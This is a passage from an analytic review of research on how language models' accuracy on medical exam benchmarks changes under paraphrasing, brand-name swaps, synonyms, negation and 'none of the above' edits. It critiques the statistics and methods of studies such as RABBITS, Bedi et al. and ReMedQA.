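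Some of GPT-4's errors may have little to do with medicine. When Bolton and colleagues added a single typo to the prompt, 7.8% of GPT-4's responses contained neither a yes nor a no, compared with 0.2% of GPT-3.5's. These responses may be why GPT-4 scored slightly lower than GPT-3.5.

The quality of the paraphrases is also uncertain. GPT-4 wrote them all, and Bolton and colleagues describe no human check. With one paraphrase per question, a few bad ones would lower the average only slightly, but they could still account for much of a drop of one or two points. They would lower all four models' scores together.

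### Abstracts with the opposite result

The reversed abstracts change the meaning of the originals. GPT-4 wrote each one from the question, the original abstract and the correct answer, with the aim of contradicting that answer. A model should switch its answer if it relies on the abstract and keep it if it relies on memory. All four models scored higher on the reversed abstracts than on the originals.

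Bolton and colleagues suggest that the rewritten abstracts were easier to understand, and their examples support this. One question asks whether Fournier's gangrene, a severe infection, is still dangerous. In the original abstract, 5 of 14 patients died. GPT-4 changed this to all 14 surviving and added a concluding sentence, which PubMedQA's abstracts normally lack, saying that the disease is "no longer as dangerous as it once was".

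The higher scores therefore suggest that the models mostly answered from the text they were given, not that they handle reversed findings better than ordinary ones. The test is also a weak measure of how a model handles the word "not", because GPT-4 changed numbers, results and conclusions together. A more precise test would change only one phrase in the abstract, such as "was associated with" to "was not associated with".

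Unrelated passages lowered scores far more than paraphrases did. Mistral fell from 0.781 to 0.484, about chance level, even though the abstract it needed was still there. The two small models evidently had more trouble finding the relevant text than handling a reworded question.

### Rewording when the answer is free text

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models*, reworded patients' questions in Chinese in two ways, one that kept the meaning and one that changed it. The table shows the effect on the answers of three chatbots, in per cent. Xu and colleagues built one of the chatbots, Doctor PuJiang.

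| Chatbot | Edit to the question | Answer has the same meaning | Different but medically sound | Different and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Meaning kept | 15 | 65 | 20 |
| ChatGPT | Meaning changed | 15 | 55 | 30 |
| ERNIE Bot | Meaning kept | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| ERNIE Bot | Meaning changed | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Doctor PuJiang | Meaning kept | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Doctor PuJiang | Meaning changed | 35 | 65 | 0 |

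Xu and colleagues count an unchanged answer as a sign of robustness whether or not the question's meaning changes. That makes sense when the meaning stays the same. When it changes, the answer should often change too, so Doctor PuJiang's 35% may be a weakness. All the percentages are multiples of five, so each row probably covers only about 20 answers.

The 10–15% figures for the meaning-preserving edits are hard to interpret because there is no baseline for how often answers change when the identical question is repeated. A chatbot that writes several sentences of advice may mention different causes or treatments each time. The third column, where the new answer is different and wrong, is more useful to a clinician. ChatGPT's 20% in that column would be about four answers.

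Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) avoided memorised questions in *BioPulse-QA* by using new ones. GPT-4o generated them from drug labels, trial records and clinical guidelines published between January 2024 and February 2025, after the training cutoffs of the four models tested. Medical experts reviewed the questions and answers. Paraphrases changed the models' F1 scores more than typing errors did. Memory of the original questions can't explain that, although a new version of a drug label may repeat a lot of old text. Like Bolton and colleagues, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues compared scores rather than individual answers.

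### Brand names in exam questions

Patients often say Advil or Tylenol, but exam questions nearly always use the generic names, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped brand and generic names in MedQA and MedMCQA to create a test called RABBITS.

They started with RxNorm, a drug-name database from the US National Library of Medicine, and extracted 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names. Swapping the names automatically caused many errors. Some brand names, such as "today" and "perform", are also ordinary words. Trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole, a combination of two antibiotics, became "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole". The program also inserted brands of veterinary drugs, and brands of creams where the patient had received the drug intravenously. Insulin and caffeine caused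 errors because they also occur naturally in the body or in food.

Gallifant and colleagues removed such names, partly with GPT-4o, and a physician then chose one brand for each generic drug, which left 525 pairs. After swapping the names again, two physicians read the results and removed any question that had become ambiguous or inconsistent. Few testers check their synonyms this thoroughly. The final test contains 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, with about two swaps per question. The original questions contained only 29 usable brand names, so Gallifant and colleagues report results only for swaps from generic to brand.

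They tested 23 models. The table shows ten of them, with accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MedQA, generic → brand | MedMCQA, generic → brand | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 → 88.4 | 90.5 → 86.5 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4 | 92.3 → 90.0 | 91.7 → 88.8 | −2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.3 → 96.0 | 98.3 → 97.7 | −0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 79.9 | −4.5 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6 → 73.0 | 68.1 → 73.9 | +4.1 |
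| Llama 3 70B | 75.1 → 72.8 | 78.2 → 66.7 | −6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 59.2 → 52.9 | −6.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.4 → 74.1 | 77.9 → 71.6 | −3.8 |
| Command R+ | 60.3 → 56.6 | 61.5 → 49.1 | −8.0 |
| Phi-3 medium | 58.5 → 53.4 | 72.4 → 60.3 | −8.6 |

The average drop across all 23 models was 3.9 points, with drops of 2.4 on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA. Gallifant and colleagues summarise this as a consistent drop of 1–10%, but some models fell outside that range. Gemini 1 Pro and the very small phi-1.5 improved, and Command R+ lost more than 12 points on MedMCQA. They also write that larger open models are more sensitive to the swap, which is true of the Llama models, but Qwen2 72B lost less than Qwen2 7B.

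Some scores for the commercial models are hard to believe. GPT-3.5 scored 98.3% on the original MedMCQA questions, well above GPT-4o and above the 83.8% that Nananukul and Kejriwal's best model reached on MedMCQA in 2026. The RABBITS questions are a selection and may be easier than the rest of MedMCQA, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-3.5 beat its much stronger successors. A scoring error seems likely, so the small drops for commercial models are weak evidence that they are more robust.

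The results for the open models are more reliable. Llama 3 70B got 40 fewer of the 348 MedMCQA questions right after the swap, which is too large a drop to be due to chance, while GPT-4 got only nine fewer right on MedQA. Gallifant and colleagues ran the commercial models at their default settings, which usually include some randomness, but did not report how much the scores vary between repeated runs. They also reported only accuracy, not flip rates.

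### Did the models memorise the questions?

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the test questions were in the models' training data and that the models partly relied on having memorised them. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for sequences of eight words or word fragments from each question. They found matches for 99.2% of the MedQA test questions but only 34.1% of the MedMCQA questions.

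If memorised wording caused the drop, the question set with more overlap should show a larger drop when the wording changes. MedQA had far more overlap but a smaller drop. Gallifant and colleagues argue that the overlap "likely explains" this difference, perhaps because a model can still recognise a well-remembered question after one word changes. But that would mean memorisation reduces the effect of the swap, which hardly supports the idea that memorisation caused the drop.

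The overlap figure is also a poor measure of memorisation, because a long patient description is likely to contain a stock eight-word phrase that occurs elsewhere. Gallifant and colleagues tested an OLMo model trained only on Dolma, and it scored 31.2% on MedQA, where guessing gives 25%. The model can't have memorised many of the answers, even though nearly all of the questions overlapped with its training text.

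A simpler explanation for the difference between the two sets is question length. The drug name may be the only clue in a short MedMCQA question, but a model that doesn't recognise the brand name can often answer a long MedQA case from the other details.

Better evidence for memorisation comes from models with extra medical training. Gallifant and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 that ranked above GPT-4 on a public leaderboard of medical models. The highest-scoring 8B version fell from 85% on the original questions to 70% after the name swap, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B fell from 60% to 53%. The extra training seems to have taught the model something about the specific questions. But its lead over the ordinary model only shrank from 25 points to 17, so about two thirds of the improvement remained after the swap.

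### What else a brand name changes

The main problem doesn't seem to be that models don't know the brand names, at least for large models. Gallifant and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions on matching brand names to generic drugs, and the larger ones got more than 97% right. However, recognising a match among a few options is easier than recalling it in the middle of a patient's case. Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In the Dolma corpus, the median generic name on their list occurs about 137,000 times and the median brand name about 700 times. A model has therefore read far more about a drug's side effects and uses under its generic name.

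A generic name can also contain a clue that the brand name lacks. The ending "-cillin" marks a type of antibiotic and "-coxib" a type of painkiller. Someone who knows these endings can guess that celecoxib is a selective COX-2 inhibitor without knowing anything else about it. Replacing celecoxib with its brand name, Celebrex, removes this clue, which makes the question harder for both people and models even though the correct answer stays the same.

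Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, found that models use drug-name endings such as "-cillin". They invented drug names such as "dimicillin" and asked ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, what the drug was. The options included "non-existent drug". The models chose the matching definition more often for names with a real ending than for completely invented words such as "dimiglimto".

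For real drugs, Mo and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent knowledge came from the ending. Let $p_{\text{real}}$ be the probability that the model gives to the right definition for the real name, $p_{\text{ending}}$ the probability when only the ending is real, and $p_{\text{fake}}$ the probability when the whole name is invented. For one set of names, the score is:

$$\text{affix score} = \frac{p_{\text{ending}} - p_{\text{fake}}}{p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{fake}}}$$

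Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.2 for dimiglimto. Dimicillin scores 0.5 above dimiglimto, and ampicillin scores 0.7 above it. The score is the first difference divided by the second, or 0.71, so most of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin comes from "-cillin". Mo and colleagues averaged the score over ten invented variants of each name. In the multiple-choice test, the ending was the main source of this apparent knowledge for 120 of 653 drugs in OLMo 3 7B and for 206 in Qwen2.5 7B.

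They didn't test brand names, so nobody has shown that lost endings explain the RABBITS results. A tester could find out by checking whether accuracy drops more when the generic names replaced by brand names have an informative ending than when they don't.

### Synonyms in newer models

No one seems to have repeated the brand-name swap on newer models. *When helpfulness backfires* reuses the RABBITS drug pairs, but it tests whether models comply with illogical requests, not whether exam accuracy still falls. The original test used models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

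The closest recent test used other medical synonyms. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, replaced medical terms with everyday equivalents from a published vocabulary. They tested four small models on 100 questions each from PubMedQA and MedQA, with temperature set to zero. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | PubMedQA, before → after | MedQA, before → after |
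|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 → 76 | 60 → 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 → 52 | 50 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 → 42 | 63 → 61 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 52 → 50 | 72 → 73 |

With 100 questions, each percentage point is a single question, so these changes could all be due to chance. The experiment is too small to detect a drop as large as the one brand names caused. Zhao and Yang changed only the questions in PubMedQA and left the abstracts in medical language, so a model could still find the original terms there.

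One of Zhao and Yang's MedQA cases describes a patient with lupus and a blood clot. After synonyms replaced the names of blood tests such as prothrombin time, Llama and Mistral switched from the right option to a wrong one. Zhao and Yang think the new names made it harder to match the test results in the question with the answer options.

Synonyms lowered the scores of older systems much more. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) found that synonyms reduced the scores of BERT-based models by an average of 30.8% relative to the original. This figure isn't comparable with the drops in question answering, because the task was to find and label medical terms in a text, which depends directly on the words that changed.

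### Edits to health terms and to other words

A wrong or missing word might matter more if it is a medical one. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, using typing errors, words that sound alike and deleted words, but not synonyms. They tested a GPT model, Llama and the older medical model BlueBERT. The tasks were to label the emotion of tweets, sort medical abstracts by type of disease, and answer questions about a patient's discharge summary.

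Scores rose or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases. Joshi and colleagues counted each combination of model, task and edit three or four times, once for each scoring method, so the 270 cases cover only 72 separate combinations. Of these, 40 were stable or better, which is almost the same share.

In question answering, the GPT model's score rose in 15 of 27 cases, fell by more than 5% in 11 and stayed about the same in one. The increases are unlikely to reflect better medical knowledge, since the edits damaged the questions. The scoring compares the wording of an answer with a reference, so a higher score may just mean that the model used more of the reference's words. Without repeated runs of the original questions, it isn't clear how much of the change in scores came from the edits.

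Deleting words did the most harm, but it often changes a question's meaning. In one example, a question about a patient's "scleral icterus and overall quality of life" was cut to "scleral and overall quality of". A poor answer to such a question doesn't necessarily show a weakness in the model.

To compare medical terms with other words, Joshi and colleagues grouped the edited texts by the share of changed words that were medical and looked at the median question-answering score in each group. The scores varied visibly between groups at the lowest level of editing, but differed little at higher levels. Overall, scores tended to be lower when more of the changed words were medical.

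They conclude that models are more sensitive to damaged medical terms when there are few errors. This is plausible, but they report no statistical test for it, and they describe the pattern as varied and not obvious in the overall figures. The groups also contain different texts, and those in which most of the changed words are medical probably had more medical words to begin with, which may make them harder. A fairer test would make two versions of each question, one with an error in a medical term and the other with the same kind of error in an ordinary word.

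Joshi and colleagues also read some of the abstracts and found that errors in minor words such as "in" usually made no difference, while errors in key medical terms usually lowered performance. In one exception, an abstract about carcinoma of the gallbladder had the label "digestive system disease", but the model predicted "neoplasm" (tumour). When an edit damaged the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model predicted the expected label instead. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as the edit removing a distraction. But gallbladder cancer is both a tumour and a disease of the digestive system, so the model's first answer was reasonable, and the edit raised the score by removing the most important fact in the abstract.

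### Similarity scores and a missing "not"

Many testers of free-text answers use a program to judge whether two answers mean the same. One common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. For embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

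The weakness is easiest to see with a very simple embedding that records only which words a sentence contains. "Amoxicillin is effective against influenza" has five words. Adding "not" gives a six-word sentence that shares all five, so the similarity between the dangerous claim and its correct opposite is $5/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or 0.91. "Amoxicillin works against the flu" means the same as the first sentence but shares only two words with it, so their similarity is 0.4.

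Modern embeddings are much better at recognising that "flu" and "influenza" are related. But they can still give a high similarity score to two sentences that differ only in a negation, because the sentences share a topic and nearly all their words.

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested five models on MedMCQA questions with changed words or sentence structure, and compared the answers with reference answers. The study relied heavily on two similarity scores, BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Its third measure was the share of valid responses. The table shows three of the models.

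| Model | Version of the question | BERTScore | USE | Valid responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 92.1 | 91.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Words changed | 89.1 | 88.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Structure changed | 87.2 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3 | Original | 94.2 | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3 | Words changed | 90.5 | 90.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3 | Structure changed | 89.9 | 90.2 | 94.8 |
| BioBERT | Original | 89.1 | 87.1 | 98.1 |
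| BioBERT | Words changed | 86.1 | 82.0 | 95.7 |
| BioBERT | Structure changed | 83.7 | 79.1 | 93.4 |

Alkaeed acknowledges that these similarity scores can miss negation, timing and the stage of a disease, so a model may look robust even when it gets something important wrong. A correct answer in different words can also lose a few points, so a lower score isn't proof of a medical error. MedMCQA has an answer key, and checking whether the model chose the same option would have avoided both problems.

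Alkaeed's conclusions are far stronger than these numbers support. He writes that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful outputs, and that clinicians can't reliably trust models that behave this way. Yet most scores fell by only two to six points. The largest drops, both on USE, were about eight points, for BioBERT and for BioLlama3, a medical version of Llama 3. He classes scores above 0.9 as "very stable" and those between 0.7 and 0.9 as "moderately stable", and all his results fall in these two ranges. The most dramatic failure he describes, a change of diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs, is a single example.

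The figures for valid responses are also unclear. Alkaeed calls them accuracy in his conclusion, but BioBERT can't plausibly have answered 98% of MedMCQA questions correctly without training on the task. They more likely measure how often the model gave a usable answer. A figure such as 99.23% also can't be a simple percentage of the 100 questions he reports using.

Alkaeed also used similarity to choose the edits. For each medical term, his program picked the possible synonym with the most similar embedding. It correctly replaced "fever" with "pyrexia", but it also replaced "auscultation" with "stethoscope". Auscultation is the act of listening to the body, and a stethoscope is the instrument for it. The two words have similar embeddings because their topics are close, but swapping them can make a question nonsensical. A model that answers such a question wrongly hasn't failed an invariance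 test, because the edit changed the meaning.

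## Medical exam questions that ask for the wrong options or lose the right one

Substituting brand names or paraphrasing an exam question does not change its right answer. Two other edits change the answer but leave the patient's case as it was. One asks for the wrong options instead of the right one, and the other replaces the right option with "none of these". A program can apply either edit to almost any multiple-choice question that has an answer key.

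One MedQA question describes a three-week-old boy whose left forefoot turns inward. The foot straightens when a doctor tickles its outer edge, so it will probably correct itself, and the right next step is reassurance. The edits look like this:

| Version | Task | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Choose the most appropriate next step | A: foot brace; B: fusing the joints; C: reassurance; D: cutting the joint capsules | C |
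| Wrong options | Choose the three incorrect options | The same | A, B and D |
| Right option replaced | Choose the most appropriate next step | C becomes "None of the provided options" | C |

### Questions that already contain "except"

Exam writers use negation too. One MedMCQA question lists four ways in which bacteria in a biofilm might resist antibiotics and asks for the exception. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a model built on Qwen3-8B got 34.9% right when the question contained "except", "not", "false", "incorrect" or "least", and 48.7% otherwise. Every model trained for the paper had a gap of 5 to 14 points.

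These models are small programs that score each option using embeddings from a language model, so the result may not hold for chatbots. A question about what is not true probably has an embedding close to true statements on the same topic, which would make the true options look like the best match. The paper offers this explanation but does not test it. The negated questions may also cover harder material. Comparing each question with an edited version of itself avoids that problem.

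### Replacing the right answer in 68 MedQA questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the right option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the correct choice, and the 68 questions where it was became the test set.

Six models answered both versions of each question and had to reason step by step. Bedi and colleagues expected a model that really reasons to do equally well on both, because both require the same medical reasoning. A model that has learned to associate certain cases with certain answers should do worse when the familiar answer is missing.

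| Model | Right answers, original (of 68) | Right answers, edited (of 68) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 38.2 |

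The model names in the three middle rows are uncertain. They follow the order of the published table, but the paper's text attributes the drop of 26.5 points to GPT-4o, 33.8 to Claude and 36.8 to Gemini. The two smallest drops clearly belong to DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only models tested that were trained to reason at length before answering.

Most of the drops are far too large to be due to chance, but DeepSeek-R1's drop of six questions is borderline. Bedi and colleagues call it significant, using a test that compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went the other way. In the exact form of that test, a net drop of six is significant if the model lost six answers and gained none (p = 0.03), but not if it lost seven and gained one (p = 0.07). The published confidence intervals can't resolve this, because they are all multiples of 1/74 and so evidently come from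 a set of 74 questions, not the final 68.

### Medical reasoning or exam habits

Bedi and colleagues conclude that a system whose accuracy falls from 80% to 42% when a pattern is disrupted would be unreliable in a clinic. An obvious objection is that the edit tests exam habits. MedQA questions typically ask for the "most likely" or "most appropriate" option, and one option is always right, so a model that picks the best of the three remaining options is following the usual rules. Bedi and colleagues don't address this objection, and nobody seems to have published a reply that makes it. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, ask more broadly whether licensing exams, which are accepted for people, are valid tests of language models at all.

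"None of the other answers" was correct in every edited question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Bedi and colleagues didn't include control questions in which it was a wrong option. Those would have shown how readily each model chooses it regardless of the case.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, show how much this can matter. They made the same kind of edit to five-option questions from the final exam for Polish medical graduates, which exists in Polish and English. The models had to answer immediately with a letter. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the 21 models.

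| Model | Polish, original → edited | English, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3 → 52.8 | 89.0 → 57.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.4 → 12.6 | 82.6 → 14.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 50.6 → 5.4 | 58.9 → 5.2 |
| MediPhi | 33.5 → 61.0 | 63.5 → 20.1 |

MediPhi, a small medical model, answered only a third of the original Polish questions correctly, but 61% of the edited ones, where the right option has been removed and the correct choice is "None of the answers is correct". Medical knowledge can't plausibly explain the higher score, and Lasik and colleagues conclude that the model selects that option too readily in Polish. In English, where it has far more medical knowledge, its score on the edited questions is only a third of its Polish score. MediPhi's scores on the edited questions therefore depend mostly on how readily it selects that option, and hardly on its medical knowledge.

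The wording of the option also matters. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-3.5 answered school-level mathematics problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. It scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read "None of the above". Each problem had only one right answer, so none of the other four options was defensible.

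In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), three models scored between 82.8% and 97.1% on MedQA, and adding the option "Unknown" alongside the right answer barely changed their accuracy. This suggests that the models in Bedi's experiment weren't merely confused by an unfamiliar option, although "Unknown" doesn't mean that every other option is wrong.

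Another possible cause of the drops is that the models had memorised the exam questions. Lasik and colleagues looked for signs that six of their models had seen the Polish questions in training. They found limited evidence, and the amounts didn't match the sizes of the drops. Signs of exposure were also no weaker for the 2026 exam than for the 2015 one, which suggests the method was mostly detecting something other than memory.

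Even if the drop comes from an exam habit, the habit could do harm outside exams. If a patient asks whether a rash is eczema or psoriasis when it is actually ringworm, a model that always picks from the listed options would mislead them. Bedi and colleagues didn't test such questions, so the size of the problem in ordinary use is unknown.

### Seven versions of each question in ReMedQA

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, used both edits in a much larger experiment. They took 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 895 from the six medical subjects of MMLU, a general collection of exam questions. Eleven models answered seven versions of each question:

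- the original
- the right option always in position D
- no letters in front of the options
- Roman numerals instead of letters
- a request for the three incorrect options
- the right option replaced with "None of the provided options"
- no options, so that the model answers in its own words

For the last version, GPT-4.1 rewrote the final sentence of each question and rejected questions that made no sense without their options. This removed questions with "not" or "except", so ReMedQA leaves out the most common form of negation in real exams.

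Cocchieri and colleagues use two main scores. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions, which is the same as all-variants accuracy. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. With $a_{i,v}$ for the answer to version $v$ of question $i$:

$$\text{ReCon} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_{i,1} = a_{i,2} = \dots = a_{i,7}]$$

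A program translates each answer back into the original options so that the answers can be compared. In the newborn's foot example, naming A, B and D as incorrect counts as choosing C, and so does choosing "None of the provided options".

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | ReAcc (%) | ReCon (%) | ReAcc without the "none" version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4 | 58.0 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
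| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 68.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.0 | 43.4 | 49.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 35.8 | 39.8 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 8.9 | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| Med42 8B (medical Llama 3) | 58.0 | 12.9 | 19.2 | 29.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1 | 14.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| MediPhi (medical Phi-3.5) | 54.9 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 27.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 20.8 |
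| MedGemma 4B (medical Gemma 3) | 52.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 24.9 |

GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across all seven versions, with the three question sets weighted equally, but it got only 58.0% of the questions right every time. It gave the same wrong answer every time to about 5% of the questions.

### Which versions cause the errors

The next table shows accuracy in per cent on four of the seven versions.

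| Model | Original | Choose the incorrect options | "None" is correct | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 90.1 | 64.1 | 85.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1 | 86.0 | 63.5 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 82.2 | 55.2 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4 | 73.8 | 42.0 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6 | 31.2 | 30.1 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 39.6 | 15.0 | 67.5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6 | 40.7 | 5.9 | 69.9 |

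Asking for the incorrect options made almost no difference to GPT-5-mini but more than halved Llama 3 8B's score. Chance can't explain the drop, because there are four ways to choose three options out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time in both versions. The small models may default to naming the right option, much as the models Yoon and colleagues tested often kept answering "Madrid". They may also have had trouble listing three letters in the required format.

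Replacing the right option caused the largest drop for every model. Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both experiments, with nearly identical results. On MedQA it fell from 83.1% to 41.7% in ReMedQA, and from 80.9% to 42.6% in the test by Bedi and colleagues.

That agreement is useful because Cocchieri and colleagues don't report having a clinician check the edited options. The clinician in the earlier experiment rejected 32 of 100 MedQA questions, presumably often because one of the remaining options was acceptable. ReMedQA's filter removed only 14 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. Many of its "none" questions may therefore have another defensible answer, and a model that chose it would be marked wrong. But if such questions caused most of the errors, Llama should have done clearly better on the 68 questions the clinician approved. With so few questions, a difference of ten points could have gone unnoticed.

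The other edits to the options mostly had small effects, but using Roman numerals lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 90.6% to 80.8%, and both GPT-OSS models lost about five points. None of the eight models from other companies, including the weakest, lost more than 1.1 points. Because only OpenAI's models had large drops, the cause seems more likely to be how they write the numerals, or how the scoring program reads them, than a lack of medical knowledge.

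The scores for answers in the models' own words look too high. All six small models scored higher without options than with them, and Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that wrong options distract small models. But the twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested each lost between 24 and 40 points when the options were removed.

The grading may explain part of the difference. In ReMedQA, one language model matches each free answer to the closest option. If nothing matches, a stronger model judges whether the answer is still medically valid. In one case, the question depended on a missing photograph of a patient's nails. GPT-5-mini guessed iron deficiency, which fits none of the options, and the stronger model marked it correct. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the stronger model's judgements and found about 81% fully correct and 7% partly acceptable. At most 10% of answers on any question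 set went to the stronger model, so its mistakes alone can't account for a gain like Gemma's 12 points.

### From 84.4% to 58.0%

Suppose GPT-5-mini's errors were independent, so that a mistake on one version of a question made a mistake on another no more likely. With 84.4% accuracy on each version, the share of questions it got right in all seven would be:

$$0.844^7 \approx 0.305$$

If GPT-5-mini's errors were independent, the share of questions it got right every time would be the product of its seven accuracies. For a given average, that product is largest when all seven are equal, so the share would be at most about 30%. The actual share is 58.0%, so the errors must cluster on certain questions.

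Differences between the question sets explain some of the clustering. GPT-5-mini averaged 89.8% on both MedQA and MMLU but 73.6% on MedMCQA. Multiplying the seven accuracies within each set gives 46%, 46% and 10%, or 34% on average. The actual ReAcc scores were 65.9%, 69.0% and 39.1%, so errors also cluster strongly within each set.

GPT-5-mini's ReAcc could not have exceeded 64.1%, its accuracy on the "none" version, because ReAcc counts a question only if the model answers all seven versions correctly. Its ReAcc was 58.0%, so about nine in ten of the questions it got right in the "none" version were also right in the other six. Most of the gap between 84.4% and 58.0% therefore comes from the "none" edit. When a large model was inconsistent, usually only one of its seven answers differed from the rest.

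Cocchieri and colleagues describe the seven versions as semantically equivalent, and treat a changed answer as a sign of unreliability. That is fair for a new position, missing letters or Roman numerals. But asking for the incorrect options reverses the task, so the correct response is a different set of options. Replacing the right option also changes the task, because the model has to decide whether any option is good enough instead of finding the best one. A model could be completely stable under edits that do preserve meaning and still have a low ReAcc, because the score mixes invariance tests with something closer to directional expectation tests.

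Ordinary variation between runs also lowers the scores, but Cocchieri and colleagues report no repeat-run baseline, so the size of the effect is unknown. Each model answered each version once, and the models that reason before answering ran at their default settings, which include some randomness.

Cocchieri and colleagues also limited how much the models could reason, mainly to save money. They ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at a low reasoning setting and the GPT-OSS models at a medium one, and they acknowledge that this may understate what the models can do. The limit probably matters most for the "none" version, where a model has to rule out every option. The newest models in the experiment date from August 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

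### Medical training and the missing answer

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training brings no gain in robustness, which is a fair summary of the mixed results over all seven versions. Med42 had a higher ReAcc than the ordinary Llama 3 8B (12.9% against 8.9%), but MediPhi and MedGemma did worse than the general models they were built from.

Without the "none" version, all three medical models beat their general counterparts, by 1.9 to 9.8 points. Cocchieri and colleagues think medical training may teach a model to assume that one of the options is always right. MedGemma's results fit this idea well. It correctly chose "none" on only 5.9% of the questions, compared with 15.0% for Gemma 3 4B, and its scores on the edited Polish exam were slightly lower still. But Med42 and Llama 3 8B scored about the same on the "none" version (29.4% and 30.1%).

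A model can also have a higher ReAcc because it knows more, so ReCon, which ignores whether the answers are right, is a better measure of stability. Without the "none" version, MedGemma's ReCon was 4.7 points higher than Gemma's, MediPhi's was 0.9 points higher than Phi's, and Med42's was 1.9 points lower than Llama's. Three pairs of small models are too few to show what medical training does in general, especially for large models.

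### Answering from the options alone

Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the question and showed three models only the options. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the options in their original form, the models scored:

| Model | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.0 | 36.6 | 48.4 |

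Some of these answers draw on medical knowledge. GPT-5-mini inferred from the four options for the newborn's foot that the question was probably about a forefoot that turns inward, which usually corrects itself, so it chose reassurance. Other answers were lucky. One hidden question asked how long a dental material takes to set, and the options were four lengths of time. GPT-5-mini connected the options with a muscle relaxant that lasts three to four minutes and chose "3-4 mins", which was right.

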